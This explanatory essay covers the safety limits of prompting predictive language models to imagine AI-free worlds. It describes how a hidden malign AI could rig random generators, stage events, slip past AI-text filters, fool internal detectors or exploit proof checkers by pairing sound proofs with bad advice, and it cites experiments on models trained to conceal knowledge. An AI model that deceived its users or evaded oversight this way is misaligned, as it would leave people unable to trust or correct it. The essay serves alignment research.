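If people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to ignore the predictor, and a hidden AI would certainly make them do so, the probability of a hidden AI would be 50 percent. The generator lowers this to 9 percent even when one hidden AI in ten would rig it. The proposal helps, but it never lowers the probability below the prior, and using a rare number makes it much more sensitive to tampering. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* includes a similar idea among its open questions, in which users commit to doing something if they roll a 1 on a billion-sided die. As the last row shows, that would require extraordinary confidence that the die was not rigged.

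Apart from the risk of tampering, a lucky number could strengthen the simulation explanation, because it is a convenient thing to happen in a simulation. The people in the described world might notice this too and change their behavior. Other AI systems there could also predict what the ignored model would have said, and people might read those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the generator would probably work properly only if the user also described a world with no powerful AI, friendly or not, so it can't replace an AI-free world.

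### Documents from before computers

If a document really dates from 1935, no AI wrote it. But the date in a prompt is only part of the text, so the probability of a hidden AI depends on how often such dates are false.

Suppose the predictor estimates that 1 in 10,000 documents labeled 1935 comes from the 2020s, and that an AI wrote a tenth of those. For an ordinary lecture on geometry, the probability of an AI author is then about 1 in 100,000, lower than in most of the designs described so far. Now suppose the text proves a modern theorem, and that the chance of writing it is 1 in 1,000,000 for the mathematicians of 1935, 1 in 1,000 for those of the 2020s, and 100 percent for an AI. The probability of an AI author rises to about 90 percent.

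An early date is therefore the most helpful of these observations when people of that time could have written the requested text. The predictor must also treat that date as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues' results on verb tenses suggest that a real model may repeat a date without doing so. One forum commenter imagined the opposite failure, in which a model told that it was built in 2030 concludes that the year is really 2021 and that 2030 is a simulation.

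### Replies and formal results

Few people have responded to this limit in print. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a follow-up written just over a year after the paper, describes reactions to the paper as mostly positive but discussion as minimal, and suggests that the paper's length partly explains the lack of discussion.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it "clearly not fully true" that every malign AI knows exactly what users will condition on and can always fake it, and they expect any failure to do so to help users. This is a good reason to think q is below 1, but it doesn't affect the limit set by an AI that does nothing, because such an AI needs no foresight.

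In probability theory, observations can reduce a hypothesis's probability from above zero to zero only if the hypothesis makes those observations impossible. If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, no amount of evidence can distinguish between them.

Evidence can accumulate if it is even slightly more likely in an AI-free world than in a world with a hidden AI. Suppose a hidden AI has a 90 percent chance of passing each monthly inspection, independently of the others, and an AI-free world always passes. Fifty clean reports then reduce the odds of a hidden AI nearly 200-fold. But an AI that hides well one month probably hides well the next. If a fifth of hidden AIs would pass every inspection, the odds can't fall below a fifth of their original value, however many clean reports the user adds.

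A forum discussion of a related problem shows what a stronger guarantee might require. The participants discussed how a system that imitates a person, and can consult that person, could keep the probability of a catastrophe within (1 + ε) times the risk from the person alone. They expected the number of consultations to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. The proponent thought such a guarantee was possible but had not proved it, and their closest proven bound included a constant factor of about 40. The proponent also argued that giving treacherous hypotheses a higher prior than the correct one would increase the number of consultations needed at most linearly. The person's real answers can refute a treacherous hypothesis that predicted different ones. Someone who conditions a model on an AI-free world has nobody to consult, because everyone in that world is part of the prediction.

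Another way around the limit would be to stop relying on observations. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* discusses whether developers could train a model to accept an "omniscient narrator", whose statements about the world it treats as true. The user could then state that no AI exists. It would be hard to train the model to interpret the narrator correctly, because developers can label examples only with what they believe. If a hidden AI had fooled everyone, they would label the world as free of AI. The model could fit all their examples equally well by learning that the narrator reports what well-informed people think.

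Restricting the hypotheses a model can consider does not, in principle, carry the same risk as conditioning, since a model that cannot represent a hidden AI won't infer one from any prompt. The post assumes such a restriction for simulations run by aliens. It would be much harder to impose for hidden AIs, because a model that knows about AI and deception can combine the two.

All these limits apply to a predictor that follows Bayes' rule. A real model might treat the documents as genuine and assign no probability to a hidden AI. The limits would not apply to that model, but the user would be relying on behavior that the prompt does not guarantee.

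### "Only safe if we were already going to be safe"

If a prompt can't rule out an AI that already exists, the method might seem pointless. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the method does nothing to reduce overall risk if simply asking a model to predict the future is safe only when the future was going to be safe anyway.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds a malign AI within 20 years. If people ask a predictor for a safety textbook from 20 years ahead, there is only a 40 percent chance that humans wrote the textbook, which is the same as the chance of avoiding a malign AI without the predictor.

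An AI-free world breaks this connection. Suppose the user describes an event that had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would stop all AI development for those 20 years, and the predictor's prior probability that an AI already exists is 0.001. If such an AI would certainly stage the event, the probability of a hidden AI rises to about 2 percent. The user then has about a 98 percent chance of getting a textbook written by a human, although the real future is as dangerous as before.

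A similar problem arises if the predictor thinks an AI may already exist. If its prior for this is 10 percent, the same prompt gives a 69 percent probability of a hidden AI, so the chance of a human textbook is 31 percent, which is worse than the 40 percent chance people have without the prompt. In this example, the prompt is better than doing nothing only if the prior is below about 7 percent.

For AI-free worlds, then, the method requires the predictor to assign a low probability to a dangerous AI already existing, but it doesn't require a safe future. This is a much weaker requirement than needing both, and people would most want the predictor's help when the present is safe but the future is dangerous. But the requirement may not always be met. As AI systems become more capable, the predictor's answers become more useful, but it also becomes harder for the predictor to rule out that someone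 has already built a dangerous AI.

### Certainty, acceptable risk and superhuman work

Observations can't make a user certain that no hidden AI exists, but few decisions require certainty. If the predictor's prior for a hidden AI is one in a million and the prompt describes events with an even chance of happening, the risk is at most about two in a million. Hubinger and colleagues, following *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, weigh this risk against the risk that somebody else causes a catastrophe while the user hesitates, and the risk that the user causes one in another way, for example because the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent. A hidden AI would probably be the smallest of the three risks at two in a million, but it might be the largest at 10 percent. Whether a prompt is safe enough therefore depends mostly on the prior, which nobody knows how to measure.

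Even a very low prior doesn't make it safe to ask for work that no group of people could do. The prompt still multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by q/x, and for such work x, the chance that people produce the text, is tiny. Suppose the prior is one in a billion and a hidden AI would certainly write the text (q = 1). For a paper that people have an even chance of writing, the probability of a hidden AI is about two in a billion. For a text that people have only a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of writing, the odds are a million to one in favor of the AI. A better AI-free world that made the prior a thousand times lower would still leave the odds at a thousand to one. A low q also reduces the odds, but x can fall far enough to offset it.

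The model could also treat the text as a fake or a work of fiction, but neither would give the user the superhuman work by humans that they asked for.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this ceiling is roughly what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Careful prompts can raise the limit of safe requests from what an ordinary person could write to this level, but no further. A good team may well be able to produce one of OpenAI's better manuscripts in five years, but a prompt in which a single university department solves 372 open problems in a week exceeds the ceiling.

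Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Describing a world that lasts for centuries would raise it, since people can accomplish more in that time, but the world would have to stay free of AI throughout. Hubinger and colleagues accept that their approach will stop working once models are capable enough. They hope the first models able to transform the world will still be below the ceiling, and that people can use them to work out how to align the models above it.

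## Remedies that change the training data or the use of the output

A prompt can lower the odds of a hidden AI only to a limited extent, because the model's prior comes from training. Developers can change that prior by changing the training data. People can also limit the damage a hidden AI's text could do, either by accepting only output that a machine can check or by examining the model's internals to see whom it is imitating.

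### Training only on old text

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model only on data up to some past date and asking it only about the years between that date and the present. The relevant prior is then the probability that a superintelligent AI already existed when the data ended. A prompt set soon after that date doesn't conflict with the training data, unlike a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020 given to a model trained on newspapers from 2021.

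Suppose a model with data up to 2026 has a prior of 1 in 1,000 for a hidden AI, and a model with data up to 2015 has a prior of one in a million. Both give people a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the requested paper, and a hidden AI would certainly write it. The probability of a hidden AI is then 91 percent for the newer model and 1 percent for the older one. The older model may lose part of this advantage because it has less data about the field and so may assign people a lower chance of writing the paper. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, its probability of a hidden AI is 9 percent.

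Several groups have built language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest such model they knew of, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces similar Polish models and also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

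A cutoff reliably excludes later text only if the documents are dated correctly. Luo and colleagues asked five of these models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and had a modern model judge the answers. The table shows how often each model added correct information that wasn't already in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
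| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column makes the data look cleaner than they probably are. TimeCapsuleLLM recalls almost nothing about its own period, so its failure to recall later events is poor evidence of a clean cutoff. If talkie recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, its 0.9 percent would imply that about 1.7 percent of the later events had leaked into its data. The same correction gives about 3 percent for TypewriterLM. The true shares could be higher, since a model has fewer chances to learn a leaked event, or lower, since some answers may be correct guesses.

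Some of the leaks are easy to recognize. Those in Talkie include information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Those in TypewriterLM included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both TypewriterLM leaks to volumes of long-running serials, which the library catalog had dated by the year the series began. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a physics version of GPT-1900, the standard model's data include some text from after 1900, and the physics version starts from a stricter dataset.

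A 1964 volume mislabeled as 1913 does little to raise the model's prior for a hidden AI, although a misdated article about OpenAI's mathematics would do more. But any misdated document teaches the model that a text labeled 1913 may come from much later, which makes a wrong date a more plausible explanation for a paper too advanced for its time.

Modern AI can also alter old text while people prepare it. Levine and colleagues found that AI systems tend to insert modern facts when they transcribe scanned pages. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and Claude Opus 4.6 as its partner in practice conversations. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed responses to use only words from a historical passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this", but they still had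 Claude Opus write the instructions for their first 1,000 examples.

Testing whether a cutoff has worked is difficult too. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if its training data did not cover them. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found a similar drop after 1840 in models whose training data continued past that year. One of these models had been trained on a collection that contained the history used in the test.

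None of these models could write anything near a breakthrough. On the harder part of a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, where random guessing scores about 25 percent, TypewriterLM scored 28 percent and talkie 36 percent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters as talkie, scored 52 percent. Levine and colleagues also showed models trained on old text example Python programs and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie turned an encoding function into a decoding function by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

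When asked to describe 2026, talkie predicted iron railroads across Europe and steamships that would link London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Ocean liners were already faster than that in 1930. The answer suggests that talkie wouldn't predict powerful AI, but also that it would be a poor guide to what a century of research would produce. Its prior for an artificial author also may not be zero, since Karel Čapek's play about rebellious robots had appeared in English by 1923.

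Larger versions may do better. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They also mention a test, proposed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A model that passed would be a much better candidate for writing research, though people would still need it to solve a problem whose answer nobody knows.

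With a later cutoff, the model would lose less ability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building a dataset now that is rich enough to train models far into the future, when newer text will contain much more AI. The best date is a compromise, because each extra year of text improves the model's knowledge of the field but may raise its prior for a hidden AI.

Experimenters could measure the second effect with ChronoGPT, a series of models listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* that has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. They could give every version the same unfinished sentence about who wrote a surprising paper and see when an AI author becomes more probable. For talkie, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation but different text. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the data from that of the design, though both models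 may be too weak to infer a hidden author.

### Filtering AI out of newer text

Developers who don't want to discard recent text could try to remove only what AI systems wrote. The training data would then still include plenty of human writing about AI. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model would learn that its "camera" never records AI output. The model could then treat an AI's existence as likely and still predict a human author.

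Such a filter lowers q, the probability that a hidden AI would bring about the requested text in the data. If the model predicts that 3 percent of AI-written text will get past the filter, the probability of a hidden AI in the earlier example falls from 91 to 23 percent. A 3 percent miss rate is plausible for ordinary documents, since the best detector in Desai and colleagues' study had about that rate. But if the hidden AI has an even chance of getting a person to write the text for it, q is 0.5 and the probability of a hidden AI is 83 percent. Hubinger and colleagues consider this possibility perhaps the most serious objection.

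They also point out that if any AI text gets through the filter, "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data, so the model is very unlikely to learn it. A filter that misses 3 percent of AI-written documents would leave 3 million out of 100 million. Those would be the ones that look most human, so the model might learn that the AI authors in its data are good at passing for people.

A more drastic filter removes text about AI, which would lower the prior probability the model assigns to a hidden AI. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues similarly filtered dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied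 it. This is a problem for an AI-free world, because a prompt about a treaty banning machine learning implies that machine learning is possible and that governments fear it.

A model may also work out what the filter removed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no single training example revealed this. Such inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts. Still, a capable model trained on text about enormous data centers, a shortage of graphics chips and translators losing their jobs could infer that some machine was doing the translators' work. Removing those clues too would mean removing much of the text about the recent economy.

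Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing from the training data whatever makes the prompt implausible. To prepare for a prompt in which governments banned AI in 2000, developers would delete everything that contradicts the ban. But the model may learn to predict the filter. If it has learned that some process deletes nearly every mention of AI, then a set of documents that never mentions AI is almost as likely in a world full of AI as in a world without any, so the absence of AI from the documents would be very weak evidence that humans produced the output.

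An old-text model doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Its data contain no reports of modern AI because nobody had built one.

### Labeling text with its real date and source

Labeling every training document with its real date and web address can weaken some false-premise explanations. A user can then ask for a document from a serious research site in 2030, which makes an April Fools' parody from another site less likely.

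In the earlier example, fiction had an 82 percent probability, the human route 16 percent and a hidden AI 2 percent. Suppose a label makes fiction a thousand times less likely and leaves the other two weights unchanged. The human route rises to about 90 percent and the hidden AI to 9 percent. This is better than the 83 and 17 percent from adding technical reviews, because many real papers never receive such reviews but every real paper has a date. But the label doesn't make a hidden AI less likely relative to a human author, since an AI can also publish on a real website on a real day.

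Hubinger and colleagues would insert the labels at random points in each document, so that the model learns that a label can appear anywhere. A user could then interrupt the model's answer, begin a label and see which date and address the model fills in. If the user asked for a paper from 1950 and the model fills in 2027, the prompt has failed to condition the model on the 1950 date. This test takes little effort and could help distinguish some of the explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart.

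Developers could try to extend the test to authors by labeling each training document as human-written or AI-written. But they would label a hidden AI's paper as human-written if it appeared under a mathematician's name, and a model that predicts labels accurately would predict that label even if it had inferred that an AI wrote the paper.

The labels also have to be right. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Users could still put false labels in prompts, provided the model has learned to predict the training data specifically and not any text that resembles it. The misdated serials show how hard that commitment is to keep. Their labels were wrong even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone and the catalog date was correct for the series.

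Developers could also use accurate dates to train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always has to predict later text from earlier text. This could encourage it to predict the real future instead of inventing stories about it. But if the documents are close together in time, the model practices only short forecasts, and if they are far apart, it gets few examples. Better forecasts wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger, because a good forecaster may assign a higher probability to future AI.

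### Accepting only what a machine can check

People could instead accept that a hidden AI may have written the answer and limit the harm it can do. Hubinger and colleagues consider requiring every answer to be a proof that a computer can check. They doubt this would work, because nobody knows how to verify most of what people want from a powerful AI this way. The checking system could also have weaknesses, especially if a person reads the output.

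More mathematics has become checkable since they wrote this in 2023. A mathematician who accepted only the results with Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release would have kept about a third of the 372 problems, which is still far more than anyone could have obtained a year earlier.

In Lean, a person writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. But they do need to check that nobody has added an extra axiom to make the proof work, and that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a theorem might establish that every AI system satisfying ten conditions will allow people to switch it off. If two of the conditions contradict each other, no system can satisfy all ten, so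 the theorem is true but useless.

The checker doesn't make a hidden AI less likely, and using it to select outputs can make one more likely. Suppose a hidden AI wrote 1,000 of 100,000 attempted proofs, and all 1,000 pass the check, while only 1 in 1,000 of the human attempts pass. The accepted proofs then include 1,000 from the AI and 99 from people, so the AI's share rises from 1 to 91 percent. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

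A proof checker does not check the text around the proof. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code showed that a checker can approve the code without anybody having verified the paper. A hostile author could exploit the same gap by attaching a sound proof to bad advice. In a plan for building a safe AI, the proof might show that a method works under certain assumptions, while the dangerous part is a paragraph explaining why a real system satisfies them.

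The safest arrangement is for nobody to read anything except the checker's verdict on a theorem that the user stated in advance. A hidden AI could then influence only whether a proof arrives. If the user submits many theorems at once, it could still draw researchers toward one approach by choosing which ones to prove. With 20 theorems that it is able to prove, it could choose among about a million patterns of success and failure. The user would also lose the ideas in the proof, which mathematicians often value more than the verdict.

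This remedy therefore suits a request for a particular theorem much better than the original request for a textbook on aligning superhuman AI. Such a textbook could contain many checked proofs, but people would still have to decide whether its definitions of safety were the right ones.

### Reading the author from the model's internals

If the model has inferred a hidden AI, its internal activity should represent that inference, whether or not it appears in the text. A solution to the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would let people extract what the predictor has inferred about the world, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, instead of its prediction of what the camera will show. Hubinger and colleagues developed their strategies for the case where no such solution is available.

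With one, a user could ask whether an AI is behind the paper and discard the paper if so. This would turn an observation conditional into a condition on a fact, which no prompt can do. It would not guarantee a useful paper. In the example where fiction started at 82 percent, excluding the AI raises that figure only to 83 percent. If the user asked for work that no group of people could do, excluding the AI would leave mostly stories, fakes and mistakes.

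A partial solution would still help. Suppose the probability of a hidden AI is 91 percent, and a detector uses the model's internals to tell whether the author is an AI, never mistaking a person for one. If it catches 90 percent of AI authors, a text that passes has a 50 percent chance of being written by an AI. If it catches 99 percent, the chance is 9 percent. An imperfect detector is therefore much more useful alongside a careful prompt, which lowers the probability of a hidden AI before the detector is used.

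The detector also has to be run at the right time. At the end of the prompt, the model may not yet favor either a human or an AI author. Each word it then generates can shift the balance toward one of them, so a reading after several pages could be much clearer than one at the start. Ideally, the detector should check those pages before any person does.

Training a detector has the same problem as training a model to trust an omniscient narrator. The detector could match every label by learning what a well-informed person would believe about the author. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this as the central obstacle, because such a detector would do very well on every test people could set but fail on the cases they need it for.

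Researchers have made some progress in extracting knowledge that models don't disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, behaved as if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Tools that examine internal activity helped uncover such secrets, but writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it finish the sentence often worked better. For a paper from an AI-free world, the equivalent would be to have the model complete an unfinished remark about who really did the work, which anyone can try without access to the model's internals.

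These secrets were much simpler than a hidden AI. The experimenters had planted them, so they knew what to look for and could tell when they had found it. Nobody has papers known to be by hidden superintelligences on which to test a detector. A detector trained on the AI systems of 2026 might misjudge an unfamiliar author, as the models in Desai and colleagues' study often did.

The model may also lack a single belief for a detector to read, as the mismatch between the years it states and the verb tenses it uses suggests. A detector could find "human" in the part of the model that answers questions about authorship while the part that chooses the next word imitates machine-written text. To rule this out, experimenters would have to change the internal feature they found and check that the text changes too.
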